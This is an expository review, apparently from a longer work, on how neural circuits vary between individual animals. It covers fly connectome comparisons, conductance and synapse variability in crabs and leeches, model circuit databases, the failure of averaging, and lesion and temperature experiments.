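The ASH neurons detect harmful stimuli in both *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus* and make the worm back away. In *C. elegans* they connect directly to the interneurons that command backward movement. In *P. pacificus* their axons take a different path and lack these direct connections, so the signal probably travels through other cells. Cook and colleagues call this possible "circuit drift", meaning that the route changes while the behaviour stays the same, but they caution that the two responses may differ in timing or other details. If the behaviour is the same,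 the same sensory neurons produce it through different wiring, and a circuit diagram from one species would give the wrong explanation for the other.

### Matching the neurons of two flies

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the connectomes of two female fruit flies. FlyWire covers one fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons, and the hemibrain covers about half of the other's. The comparison treated FlyWire's left and right sides separately, which gave three hemispheres from two flies.

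In flies, the position of a neuron's cell body is a poor guide to its identity, so the researchers relied on the shape of its branches. They digitally warped the hemibrain to fit FlyWire and used a program called NBLAST to score how closely pairs of neurons matched in shape and position. They checked a sample by eye and estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a very similar neuron in FlyWire. They then tried to match cell types, using connections as well as shape to settle difficult cases.

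They confidently matched 3,643 types between the flies. Of the types they compared, 59% had only one neuron per hemisphere. These are identified neurons in the full sense, and there seem to be more than 2,000 of them on each side of the brain. Their uniqueness is also consistent between flies. Of the neurons that were unique on both sides of FlyWire, only 3% had more than one counterpart in the hemibrain.

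Cell types with many members vary more. The largest difference was in the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells and receive near-random olfactory input. FlyWire has about 2,600 per hemisphere and the hemibrain has 1,917. One Kenyon cell type is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire, but each of its cells receives input from only about six kinds of olfactory neuron, compared with almost nine in the hemibrain. As a group, these cells have a similar share of the available input and a similar balance of excitation and inhibition in both flies. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the brain compensates for the extra cells. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two flies, and when researchers genetically added Kenyon cells in earlier experiments, each cell tended to receive more inputs rather than fewer. If the brain does compensate, the feature that flies share is a property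 of the whole group.

### What happens to a 30-synapse connection

Schlegel and colleagues grouped all the synapses from one cell type to another into a single "edge", whose weight is the number of synapses. They found 53% of the hemibrain's edges again in FlyWire, and only about 60% when they compared the two sides of FlyWire with each other, so most of the mismatch appears even within one brain. Schlegel, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome*, had also found that wiring in parts of the olfactory system varied about as much between the sides of one brain as between two brains.

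Weak edges account for most of the mismatch. An edge with a single synapse in the hemibrain has a 16% chance of appearing in both FlyWire hemispheres, while edges with more than ten synapses recur over 90% of the time. These strong edges make up 16% of all edges but contain about 79% of all synapses. Some strong edges also fail to recur. For example, one neuron on the right side of FlyWire receives 34 synapses from a cell type that makes none onto its counterparts on the left side or in the hemibrain.

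An edge can recur and still have a very different weight. Schlegel and colleagues followed edges with 30 synapses in one hemisphere to see how many they had in another:

| | Other side of the same brain | Other fly's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of synapses | 31 | 29 |
| Weakest quarter of edges | 21 or fewer | fewer than 13 |
| Weakest 5% of edges | 1 to 8 | 1 or 2 |

The averages are almost perfect, so there is little overall bias, but an individual edge may lose more than half of its synapses.

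Incomplete maps can explain some of this variation. The hemibrain captures on average only about 39% of its neurons' synaptic connections, because many tiny branches remain unattached to any cell. Suppose that an edge has 75 synapses and the map captures each independently with a probability of 40%. The expected count is 75 × 0.4 = 30, with a standard deviation of √(75 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 4.2, so roughly nine counts in ten would fall between 23 and 37. Two such edges could easily appear to have 25 and 34 synapses. The real errors are probably larger, because losing one branch removes all of its synapses at once.

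Schlegel and colleagues built a fuller model of these errors, which also included synapses that the software had missed or wrongly added. They ran it repeatedly to find the range of weights that the errors alone would produce. On average, 65% of the variation between the two sides of FlyWire fell within that range. The difference in one edge, which had 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right, also fell within it. They advise against interpreting differences of 30% or less.

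By this rule, a drop from 30 synapses to 12 looks like a real difference, but a drop from 30 to 21 may not be one. The rule, however, comes from comparing two sides of one brain, imaged with the same microscope. The two flies' brains were imaged with different kinds of electron microscopy, and the hemibrain cuts off many neurons at its edges, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra variation between the flies is biological.

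The matching method also favours agreement. Any types that researchers matched by connectivity will naturally have similar connections. The comparison covers only the types they matched confidently, which account for 46.5% of the edges in FlyWire's central brain. The remaining types may well be more variable.

### Cell types that exist in more than one brain

The researchers who built the hemibrain sorted its neurons into 5,235 types by shape. Schlegel and colleagues tested each type by looking for it in FlyWire. They found 56% of the types unambiguously and matched another 13% after merging or splitting them. They could not find 32%, which seems odd at first because almost every hemibrain neuron has a close match in FlyWire.

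Some of the missing types contained neurons cut off at the edge of the hemibrain, but Schlegel and colleagues think this was the smaller problem. About 90% of the hemibrain's types were new, and researchers had defined them from one hemisphere of one fly. When several types are very similar, even an expert looking at a single brain can't tell whether a small difference separates two types or is peculiar to that fly. The hemibrain team had split types when in doubt, expecting that others could merge them later. Instead, many of the groups had to be broken up and their neurons recombined.

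Schlegel and colleagues therefore propose defining a cell type as a group of neurons, each of which resembles a particular group in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other cell in its own. In practice, they arrange the neurons from all three hemispheres in one tree by similarity and look for the smallest branches that contain roughly equal numbers from each hemisphere.

The hemibrain type AOTU063 has six neurons in each hemisphere, all with the same general shape. Their connections divide them into two groups, each with equal numbers from all three hemispheres, so the researchers split the type in two. If one of the groups had existed only in the hemibrain, they would have attributed the difference to individual variation. In a test on a larger set of neurons in the fly's navigation centre, the method reduced 146 hemibrain types to 114. Only 44% of the new types matched an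 old type exactly, and a third recombined neurons from several old ones.

Because a group of neurons must recur in another brain to count as a type, the statement that flies share the same types is partly true by definition. The evidence that flies' brains are alike comes from how many neurons fit into such groups, how small the groups are, and whether the same types are still found when another brain is added to the comparison.

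### Adding a male fly

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) provided that test in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, which *Cell* published in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. They mapped the 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. They matched 97.5% of these neurons to types in earlier connectomes, and had to revise the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. Matching the hemibrain to FlyWire had meant revising over 44% of types. The 4% is a share of neurons and the 44% is a share of types, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that types defined across hemispheres are much more durable.

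The male also shows how easily researchers can mistake an error or an accident for a real difference. One visual neuron, present once on each side of FlyWire, was missing from the first male optic lobe mapped. From that lobe alone, researchers might have concluded that males lack the cell. Berg and colleagues found it in the other lobe, so its absence from the first was probably a developmental accident.

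In a second case, the male's olfactory neurons seemed to receive more input from the nose than those in FlyWire, which came from a female. The hemibrain also came from a female but resembled the male, so sex probably doesn't explain the difference. It very likely came from how researchers had imaged and traced FlyWire.

To look for sex differences across the whole central brain, Berg and colleagues first reduced each connectome to a graph of cell types. They discarded edges with fewer than 8 synapses in the male or 11 in FlyWire, and scaled the male's counts to allow for the different detection rates. For each remaining edge, they calculated a statistic:

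*t* = (average weight in the male − average weight in the female) ÷ (standard deviation between left and right within each sex)

An edge scores highly if it differs a lot between the flies but is similar on both sides of each fly. Even so, the test marked about 72,000 edges between types that look the same in both sexes, or 11% of such edges. The researchers re-examined the 500 types that appeared most often and changed their view of fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from tracing errors or inconsistent definitions of types. The researchers left all these edges out of their final count.

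The test failed because reconstruction errors often affect both sides of a brain in the same way. Comparing left with right is a good way to detect chance events in development, which tend to affect one side, but it often misses problems with the tissue or the images. Berg and colleagues doubt that anyone will extract biological differences by directly comparing two raw graphs, in which each neuron is a separate node. They recommend comparing graphs of cell types, together with a measure of how much individuals normally vary. This advice is sensible, but a graph of types hides any consistent differences between neurons of the same type.

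Measuring normal variation directly requires two animals of the same sex, mapped in the same way. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) compares two such maps of the male nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The two males had the same genotype, and the same group had reconstructed both nerve cords. Of the 3,425 cell types they shared, 34% had different numbers of neurons, but the patterns of connection were largely the same.

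Matsliah and colleagues also used a new method that matches cells by wiring alone, without using their shape or position. Their program pairs each neuron in one connectome with a neuron in the other, then keeps changing the pairs to increase the overlap between the two sets of weighted connections. An expert reviewed 2,899 neurons for which matching by wiring and matching by shape gave different types, and preferred the match by wiring in about 75% of cases. The method would hardly work if individual flies had very different wiring. This suggests that for a few thousand types of neuron, the pattern of connections is distinctive enough to identify a cell, even though many of the weakest connections differ between flies.

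### Wiring and individual behaviour

Schlegel and colleagues assume that connections critical to the brain's function should recur in every fly, and suggest that researchers concentrate on the strong connections that do. Bullock similarly proposed that the properties that vary between specimens are probably less important. This rule is useful for finding what flies have in common, but it doesn't help explain why one fly behaves differently from another. Many weak connections could also have a considerable effect together.

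The best evidence that differences in wiring can affect behaviour comes from the fly's visual system. In 2020, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues studied visual neurons called dorsal cluster neurons, whose wiring is more asymmetric in some flies than in others. This difference is not inherited and seems to arise by chance during development. Flies with more asymmetric wiring walked more directly towards objects. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the relationship between anatomy and behaviour disappeared, and when they made the wiring more asymmetric, the flies oriented better. These two experiments make it much more likely that the wiring causes the behaviour.

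Mellert, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila*, report a weaker link between wiring and behavior. They studied a group of nerve cord interneurons that can develop in more than one form. In strains where one unusual form was common, more flies were slow to take off spontaneously. This is a correlation between strains that differ in many other ways, so the wiring may not be the cause. These neurons also varied more in long-established laboratory strains than in strains recently taken from the wild. If that is true of other neurons, connectomes of laboratory flies may exaggerate how much wild flies differ from one another.

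Neither study used connectomes. Linking wiring to individual behaviour requires many animals, and whole-brain maps still take too much work to produce in large numbers. Proofreading the male connectome alone took an estimated 44 person-years. Researchers can instead label a few neurons and look at them with a light microscope. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* imaged more than 6,000 fly brains and found occasional anomalies. One fly had two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once per hemisphere. In another, an axon crossed to the wrong side of the brain but still reached the correct region there.

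Three or four connectomes will usually miss such variants. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes a group of neurons that sends axons to a structure on the right side of the brain in about 95% of flies, and to both sides in the other 5%. The chance that three flies all have the common arrangement is 0.95³, or 86%. Researchers would need 59 flies to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare arrangement. Existing connectomes can therefore show that a feature is common, but not that it is universal.

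### Testing one fly's wiring in other flies

Another way to test whether individual variation matters is to explain a behaviour from one fly's connectome and check whether the explanation holds in other flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulates the whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, loses voltage over time, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The connectome determines which neurons affect each other, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether its effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

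When Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar- or water-sensing neurons in the model, it accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which are required to start feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, then tested the predictions in living flies by activating the neurons with light and watching the behaviour. With the same model, they identified a small circuit for grooming the antennae.

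The wiring came from the brain of a fly that was not among those tested. If that fly's peculiarities had dominated the simulation, the predictions should have failed. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) review another case in *Connectomes*. There, the wiring suggested that two groups of neurons act as a switch between two visual pathways, and that a fly's aggressive state should affect the switch. Later experiments showed that aggression does depend on it.

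These successes are good evidence that the strong connections in some circuits are similar enough from fly to fly to support a general explanation. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, because feeding and grooming are fairly fixed behaviours. A model can also correctly predict which neurons respond without getting the strength or timing right. It is unclear how much the weak connections contributed. Removing them from the simulation, or replacing them with another fly's, would test this more directly.

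A connectome also shows a brain at only one moment, and Kyllmann and Keesey point out that the number of synapses does not translate directly into the strength of their effect. Two flies could each have 30 synapses between the same two neurons and still differ in how strongly one neuron affects the other.

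## Differences in cell properties and synaptic strength beneath the same wiring

A connectome does not directly show synaptic strengths or ion channels. To measure them, researchers have to go back to electrodes and work on animals with large neurons that they can identify in every individual. In crabs and leeches, the same identified neuron, with the same synaptic partners, can have very different conductances in different animals.

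### The same cell in different crabs

Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the IC neuron of the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. Across 22 preparations, the highest values of the three conductances were 2.9, 3.1 and 4.0 times the lowest. Each class of neuron in the ganglion has a characteristic firing pattern that stays much the same from crab to crab, even though differences this large might be expected to change it, since potassium channels affect when a cell fires and how long its bursts last.

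Some of the spread could be measurement error, but the two PD neurons in each crab's pyloric circuit offer a way to check. Researchers measured the amount of messenger RNA for two kinds of ion channel in each PD neuron. (Messenger RNA is the working copy of a gene that the cell uses to make the channel protein.) The amounts differed between crabs but were similar in the two PD neurons of the same crab. If error were the main cause of the spread, two cells from one crab should have differed about as much as cells from different crabs.

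Synapses vary too. In 22 crabs, researchers measured the inhibition that the LP neuron receives from the pacemaker cells, AB and the PDs. The unit is the nanosiemens (nS):

| Input to LP | Average conductance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| From AB | 97 nS | 32 nS |
| From the PDs | 57 nS | 23 nS |
| Combined | 154 nS | 29 nS |

The combined input had a standard deviation of only 29 nS, compared with the √(32² + 23²) ≈ 39 nS expected if the two inputs varied independently, because crabs with a strong AB synapse tended to have weak PD synapses. This looks like compensation, but the method may exaggerate it. AB and the PDs fire together, so the researchers measured one combined current and divided it between them using the voltage at which it changed direction. An error in that voltage would raise one estimate and lower the other. But the estimates can't be all error, because crabs with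 stronger PD synapses also had LP neurons that started firing later in the cycle.

The rhythm's speed varied much more between crabs than its relative timing did. Across 69 crabs, one cycle lasted from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but the neurons fired in the same order, and each started at roughly the same fraction of the cycle, which physiologists call its phase.

### Four inputs to a leech motor neuron

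In the leech, four interneurons on each side inhibit the motor neurons that drive the heart in the middle segments of the body. On one side the heart contracts in a wave from rear to front, while on the other its segments contract almost together, and the two sides regularly swap patterns. The strength of each inhibitory synapse varies three- to fivefold between leeches.

Recordings showed that the relative strengths of the inputs differed between leeches. Researchers had suspected that these might be constant, with only the overall level varying. One interneuron usually provides the strongest input to the motor neuron in segment 12, but in one leech it provided the weakest. When one input to a motor neuron was stronger than usual, the other three tended to be stronger as well, so strong inputs did not make up for weak ones.

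All 12 leeches in which the researchers recorded both the inputs and the resulting motor pattern still produced the two heartbeat patterns, but the timing within these patterns varied. On the side with the travelling wave, the motor neuron in segment 12 fired ahead of the one in segment 8 by 7% to 18% of a cycle. Wenning, Norris and colleagues (2018), in *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system*, argue that biologists have overstated how constant the output of such circuits is. Different circuits may therefore seem to produce the same behaviour partly because biologists treat rather different outputs as the same.

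The strength of any single synapse also usually correlated poorly with the timing of the motor neurons. The researchers then varied one input at a time in a computer model of the circuit, using the 12 strengths they had measured, and held everything else constant. In the model, the timing closely followed the strength of the input. Each synapse does affect the output, but in real leeches the other differences between animals hide its effect. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* goes further and proposes that each leech's pattern is unique mainly because of the strengths of its synapses, rather than the membrane conductances of its neurons.

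### Twenty million model circuits

These measurements raise the question of how different two circuits can be and still do the same job. Researchers can't set dozens of conductances at will in a living ganglion, but they can easily do so in a model. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit.

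The researchers reduced the circuit to three model neurons. One, the pacemaker, represented AB and the two PDs together, one represented LP, and one represented all the PY neurons. Each had eight membrane conductances, and seven inhibitory synapses connected them. From an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons, the researchers chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY that behaved like the real cells in isolation. This gave 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 sets of neurons.

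Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nS, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell's voltage. The three synapses onto PY could also be 1 nS. This gave 135,000 sets of synapses (5⁴ × 6³) and 20,250,000 circuits (150 × 135,000). Simulating and classifying them all took several months.

Prinz and colleagues first looked for circuits they called "pyloric-like". In every cycle, the pacemaker had to stop firing before LP started, and LP had to start before PY and stop before PY did. They then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They took 15 measures of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and required every one to fall within two standard deviations of the lobster average. They called the circuits that passed "pyloric":

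| | Number of circuits | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Pyloric-like | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 sets of neurons could produce a pyloric rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses took every tested strength, including zero, in at least one pyloric circuit, so the circuit could work without any one of them. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of pyloric circuits and never stronger than 30 nS. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters.

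The lobster ranges are wide, with periods from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, so the 452,516 circuits might have behaved quite differently from one another. To control for this, Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow pyloric circuit and found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, respectively, that matched them to within 10% on every measure. Within these groups, most synapses still varied over the full range.

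These circuits are a clear case of degeneracy, some of which is to be expected. The model has 31 conductances, 24 membrane and seven synaptic. The 15 measures can all be calculated from only about six independent numbers (the period, the lengths of three bursts, and the delays before LP and PY start). *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes the general point that a circuit has many more parameters than its output has dimensions, so many different circuits must produce the same output. The simulations also showed how far apart those circuits are, which can't be determined by counting parameters and dimensions.

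The parameters still matter. Almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, many because individually acceptable values did not work together. With one set of synapses, for example, changing the neurons alone turned a normal rhythm into one in which LP fired constantly while the other cells stayed silent.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich challenge the conclusion that real circuits are built with widely varying parameters, and question whether databases of models are suited to such questions. A database shows only which circuits could work, and development might produce a small fraction of them. The simulations also tested each circuit in just one condition. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the circuits to keep working under different neuromodulators could eliminate many of them. The measurements in crabs and leeches show that animals do use a range of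 solutions, but probably a narrower range than the database contains.

More recent modeling work has found degeneracy with other methods. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used simpler model circuits with 15 parameters and required their rhythms to have similar timing. Seven of the parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

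*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) altered either the 27 membrane conductances or the synapses of working pyloric models. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better. This is compatible with the leech work, in which synapses explain most of the individual differences. If a circuit tolerates changes in its synapses, they are free to vary, and that variation can alter the timing slightly without stopping the rhythm. The two results also come from different circuits, so each may hold only in the animal studied.

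### When the average animal does not work

Because of degeneracy, combining measurements from different animals can produce a model circuit that doesn't work. Suppose a circuit works only when two conductances, *g*₁ and *g*₂, satisfy *g*₁ × *g*₂ = 1. One animal has (0.5, 2) and another has (2, 0.5), so both circuits work. A researcher who averages the two animals gets (1.25, 1.25), whose product is about 1.56, so the average circuit fails. Measuring more animals of these two kinds would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong values.

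Golowasch and colleagues used a realistic model neuron to show that averaging the conductances of neurons that behave alike can produce a model that behaves differently. They built 2,000 versions of the neuron by choosing five conductances at random, and found 164 that fired in bursts of a single spike. They treated these as recordings of one identified neuron from 164 animals. A new model built from the average of each conductance fired three spikes per burst.

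Two of the conductances, sodium and one kind of potassium, explain the failure. To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium current to reset it after the first and enough sodium current to start the next. A neuron therefore fires only one spike if either conductance is low. On a graph with one conductance on each axis, the one-spike neurons form an L along the two axes. The average of neurons from both arms lies in the space between them, where both conductances are high enough for several spikes.

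Golowasch and colleagues built 500 more models with values within about one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations between the conductances. Only 28% of them fired single spikes, so the standard deviation was not a reliable guide to which models would do so. Graphs of each conductance alone showed a single group of neurons with mostly low values. The L shape appeared only when the researchers plotted both conductances for each neuron.

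Averaging often works. In the same model, averaging the neurons that fired two spikes per burst produced a neuron that also fired two, and the same was true for higher numbers. Golowasch and colleagues didn't know how often averaging fails in real circuits, but suggested that such failures could explain why modellers so often have to adjust measured values by hand to make a model work. Selverston blamed the failure of early models mostly on poor data, but some of those data may have been accurate and come from different animals.

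Pooling data across animals is therefore much safer for wiring than for conductances. If nearly every animal has a synapse from A to B and one from B to C, researchers can find the first in one animal and the second in another and draw both in the same diagram. But a conductance value that works in one animal may work only in combination with that animal's other values. Identified neurons let researchers match cells between animals, but researchers still need to measure several conductances in the same animal, which is difficult when they can keep electrodes in only a few cells.

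### Cutting a nerve in *Tritonia*

If two circuits produce the same output in normal conditions, changing the conditions may reveal how they differ. The neurons that generate the *Tritonia* escape swim send their axons to the other side of the brain through a bundle called the pedal commissure. When researchers cut this bundle, about half the animals can no longer swim properly, though all swam normally before.

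The difference comes from the synapses between C2 and VSI. Tamvacakis and colleagues explain that C2 contacts VSI in two places, one near VSI's cell body and one at the far end of its axon, beyond the commissure. The near contact has an inhibitory component that is strong in some animals and weak in others. This variation has no effect in an intact brain, because C2 can still make VSI fire through the far contact. Cutting the commissure removes the far contact, so C2 can excite VSI only if the inhibition at the near contact is weak. Without VSI, the rhythm breaks down.

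This was at first only a correlation, and the vulnerable animals might have differed in some other way. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, tested the explanation with a dynamic clamp. This device measures a neuron's voltage and continuously injects the current that a synapse of a chosen strength would produce, so researchers can strengthen a synapse or cancel part of it. The lesion did more damage when they increased the inhibition and less when they reduced it. Neither change affected the swim rhythm in an intact brain, so the strength of a synapse can matter in one condition and not in another.

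Many of the injured circuits recover within hours. *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* found that they do so by recruiting neurons from outside the known swim circuit, and that animals that recruit more neurons recover better. The diagram of three neuron types is thus sufficient for the normal swim but leaves out cells that help the circuit recover from injury.

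A sea slug is unlikely to suffer this particular cut in the wild, so the hidden differences may have no effect on any animal's life. Temperature is a better test in this respect, because crabs and lobsters cannot control their body temperature and the sea around them warms and cools.

### Warming and cooling a crab's ganglion

Warming speeds up the pyloric rhythm. Suppose LP normally starts 0.4 seconds into a one-second cycle. If warming shortens the cycle to half a second and LP's delay stays the same, LP will start 80% of the way through the cycle, when PY should be firing, instead of 40%. To prevent this, all the delays have to shrink in proportion to the cycle, although they depend on many different channels and synapses. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that in crabs they do over a permissive range of temperatures, so the phases stay the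 same as the frequency rises.

The rhythm fails beyond that range. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023) describes experiments that cooled and then heated ganglia from two species of shore crab. The pyloric rhythm stayed regular across a range of about 30°C in both species, though its phases shifted differently in each. It stopped at the hot and cold ends, at the same temperatures whether the ganglia were cooled or heated first.

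Temperature is therefore a stricter test than the one applied to the 20 million model circuits. Two sets of conductances that give the same rhythm at 15°C may respond differently to heat, and only one of them may still work at 25°C. Crabs that live through warm and cold seasons presumably have one of the fewer sets that work across the whole temperature range. The temperature experiments are less informative than the *Tritonia* lesion in one respect, because they show when a circuit fails but not which conductance made it fail.

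### Differences between animals and changes within one

A researcher who measures each animal only once cannot tell whether a difference between two animals is lasting. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* also swims when something harmful touches it, but on any given day fewer than 30% do. When researchers tested the same animals on different days, an animal that swam on one day often did not swim on another.

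Individual *Pleurobranchaea* differ in whether they swim, and their isolated brains differ in whether they produce the swim rhythm, so the cause is in the brain. The animal's As neurons, which release serotonin, correspond to the DSIs in *Tritonia*'s swim circuit, and its A1 neuron corresponds to C2. Serotonin from the As neurons strengthens A1's synapses in brains that produce the swim rhythm but has no effect in brains that don't. Researchers then removed individual A1 cell bodies and measured their gene activity. A1 neurons from animals that swam had active genes for two kinds of serotonin receptor, while those from animals that didn't swim had no detectable activity in any serotonin receptor gene. C2 in *Tritonia*, which swims reliably, always has both kinds.

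The same question may apply to the *Tritonia* lesion experiments. Tamvacakis and colleagues point out that the differences in the C2-to-VSI synapse could reflect each animal's recent history and might change over time. Some of the spread in crab conductances could also come from such changes, since researchers usually measure each ganglion only once.

The leech evidence is better because Wenning and colleagues compared several sources of variation. On one side of a leech, timing varied little from one heartbeat to the next, and little more when that side returned to the same pattern after the two sides had swapped patterns. The differences between leeches are therefore more than moment-to-moment noise, though this kind of recording can't rule out changes over days. Differences between the left and right sides of one leech were sometimes much larger than the variation within a side. According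 to *Motor Systems*, a commentary on this work, the two sides of one leech can differ as much as two leeches do, even though both sides have the same genes. Wenning and colleagues still attribute much of the variation between leeches to genes and life history. Chance during development must also contribute, as it does to the wiring of flies.

### Matching neurons in different circuits

Identified neurons can be matched between species as well as between individuals. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending the body from side to side. In *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors* (2017), Akira Sakurai and Paul Katz found that the two species swim using matching neurons that are connected differently. When they blocked some of the synapses in *Dendronotus* with a drug, its swim rhythm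 failed. They then used a dynamic clamp to add artificial synapses arranged as in *Melibe*, and the rhythm returned.

The cells of one species can therefore work in a version of the other's circuit. This is stronger evidence of degeneracy than a computer model provides, because the researchers directly changed the connections between real neurons. Matching neurons and matching behaviour in two species are therefore not enough to show that they share a mechanism.

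### What a wiring map leaves undetermined

The opposite problem arises when the connections are known but the properties of the cells are not. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in *Prediction of Neural Activity in Connectome-Constrained Recurrent Networks* by simulating pairs of networks. The "teacher" network stood for a brain whose connectome is available. The "student" had the same connections but different cell properties, which the researchers adjusted until it produced the same output as the teacher. The student's internal activity often remained quite different from the teacher's, so a perfect wiring map and a correct output were not enough to recover how the network worked.

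Recording from a small subset of the teacher's neurons largely solved the problem, because a student constrained to match those neurons also reproduced the activity of the rest. This suggests that researchers with a connectome may need to record from far fewer cells than the brain contains, although they would have to identify the same cells in the living animal and in the connectome.

The whole-brain simulation of the fly correctly predicted responses to taste from wiring and transmitters, without measured properties for each cell. The two results are compatible if some circuits depend more on wiring than others do. A circuit that carries a signal mostly in one direction through strong connections may not need finely matched cells, but a circuit whose rhythm depends on how fast each cell recovers from inhibition probably does.

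### Does variation mean that a property is unimportant?

The synapse from LP to PY is the only one that has to stay weak in nearly all the working models, and it is also weak in real lobsters. This fits Bullock's rule that properties that vary between specimens probably matter less, since a property that hardly varies is then a good candidate for one that matters.

The reverse inference is much less reliable. In the worked example above, *g*₁ varies fourfold between the two animals, yet changing it alone in either animal would break the circuit. The product of the conductances stays constant, but measuring them one at a time would not reveal this. The inhibition of LP may be a real example, since the contributions from AB and the PDs each varied more, relative to their averages, than the total did. In the leech model, each synapse clearly affected timing when the researchers held the others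 constant.

The lesion experiment exposes a different weakness in Bullock's rule. Animals with strong and weak inhibition from C2 to VSI swim equally well because that inhibition is unimportant in an intact brain, not because something else compensates for the difference. The rule would correctly leave the inhibition out of a model of the normal swim, but that model could not predict which animals could swim after the cut. Bullock's suggestion is a reasonable way to start modelling one behaviour in one condition. Before discarding a variable property, though, researchers should check whether it varies together with something else and whether it matters when conditions change.

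Bullock also thought unexplained variation in behaviour was "strong evidence for unknown modulating factors" and only weak evidence that behaviour is random. This view has held up better, and the serotonin receptors in *Pleurobranchaea* are a good example of such a factor.

Researchers could discover these differences only because every crab has the same identifiable cells. If a researcher records from one of the five PY neurons in each of two crabs and gets different conductances, the crabs may differ, or the recordings may come from two PY neurons that would differ within any one crab. Each crab has only one LP neuron, so a difference between LP neurons from two crabs must come from a difference between the crabs or in their states when they were measured.

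## Circuits explained without individually identified neurons

Most neurons cannot be matched across individuals as clearly as the crab's LP neuron. A rat's brain has roughly 200 million neurons, and nobody expects to find a particular one in another rat. But explaining a circuit does not require identified neurons. Most vertebrate circuits and some insect ones lack them, and researchers have explained several of these circuits by studying groups of cells and the rules that connect them.

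### Sets of equivalent cells

Bullock extended the idea of an identifiable neuron to sets of equivalent cells, which might have two, ten or a hundred members. The members of a set match on every criterion, including where their input comes from and where their output goes, and differ from all other neurons. Two touch neurons that serve different fingers therefore belong to different sets, even if they look the same and use the same transmitter.

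The number of sets is then the number of kinds of neuron. Bullock roughly estimated 3,000 kinds in *Aplysia*, 20,000 in a lobster and two million in a rat, or about 100 neurons per kind in the rat. He offered these figures for others to correct. They are far higher than the dozens or hundreds of kinds biologists usually spoke of, because he counted differences in connections as well as in anatomy and chemistry.

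If the members of a set are equivalent, researchers can pool results from any of them as they would for a named cell. Meinertzhagen (2018), in *The world of the identified or digital neuron*, similarly says the advantage of insects is that researchers can return to the same neuron "or neuron type". Cell types are usually looser than Bullock's sets, though, and two members of a type may connect to different cells. A pooled diagram then shows how likely a connection is instead of whether it exists.

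Suppose researchers test 100 pairs of neurons, one pair per animal, and find a synapse from type A to type B in 30 of them. The estimated probability of a connection is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. But two different circuits could produce this result. Each A cell might contact 30% of the B cells at random, or half of the A cells might contact 60% of the B cells and the other half none. Testing more single pairs can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to test each A cell with several B cells in the same animal, or find another feature that separates the two kinds of A cell.

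### Swimming in lampreys and zebrafish

The lamprey, an eel-like jawless fish, swims by sending waves of bending down its body. Its isolated spinal cord produces the same rhythm when researchers add a drug that mimics the transmitter glutamate. The cord has about 100 segments, each with many interneurons. In 1987, James Buchanan and Sten Grillner described a class of interneurons that excites motor neurons and other interneurons on the same side. Another class sends axons across the midline and inhibits the opposite side, which explains why the two sides alternate.

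Researchers tested this account by manipulating whole classes of cells or connections, so they didn't need to find the same interneuron in two lampreys. When they blocked the transmitter of the inhibitory cells with strychnine, the left and right sides fired together instead of alternating. Lorenzo Cangiano and Grillner later cut the cord lengthwise, which removed every crossing connection, and found that each half could still produce a rhythm. The crossing cells therefore coordinate the two sides but aren't needed for the rhythm.

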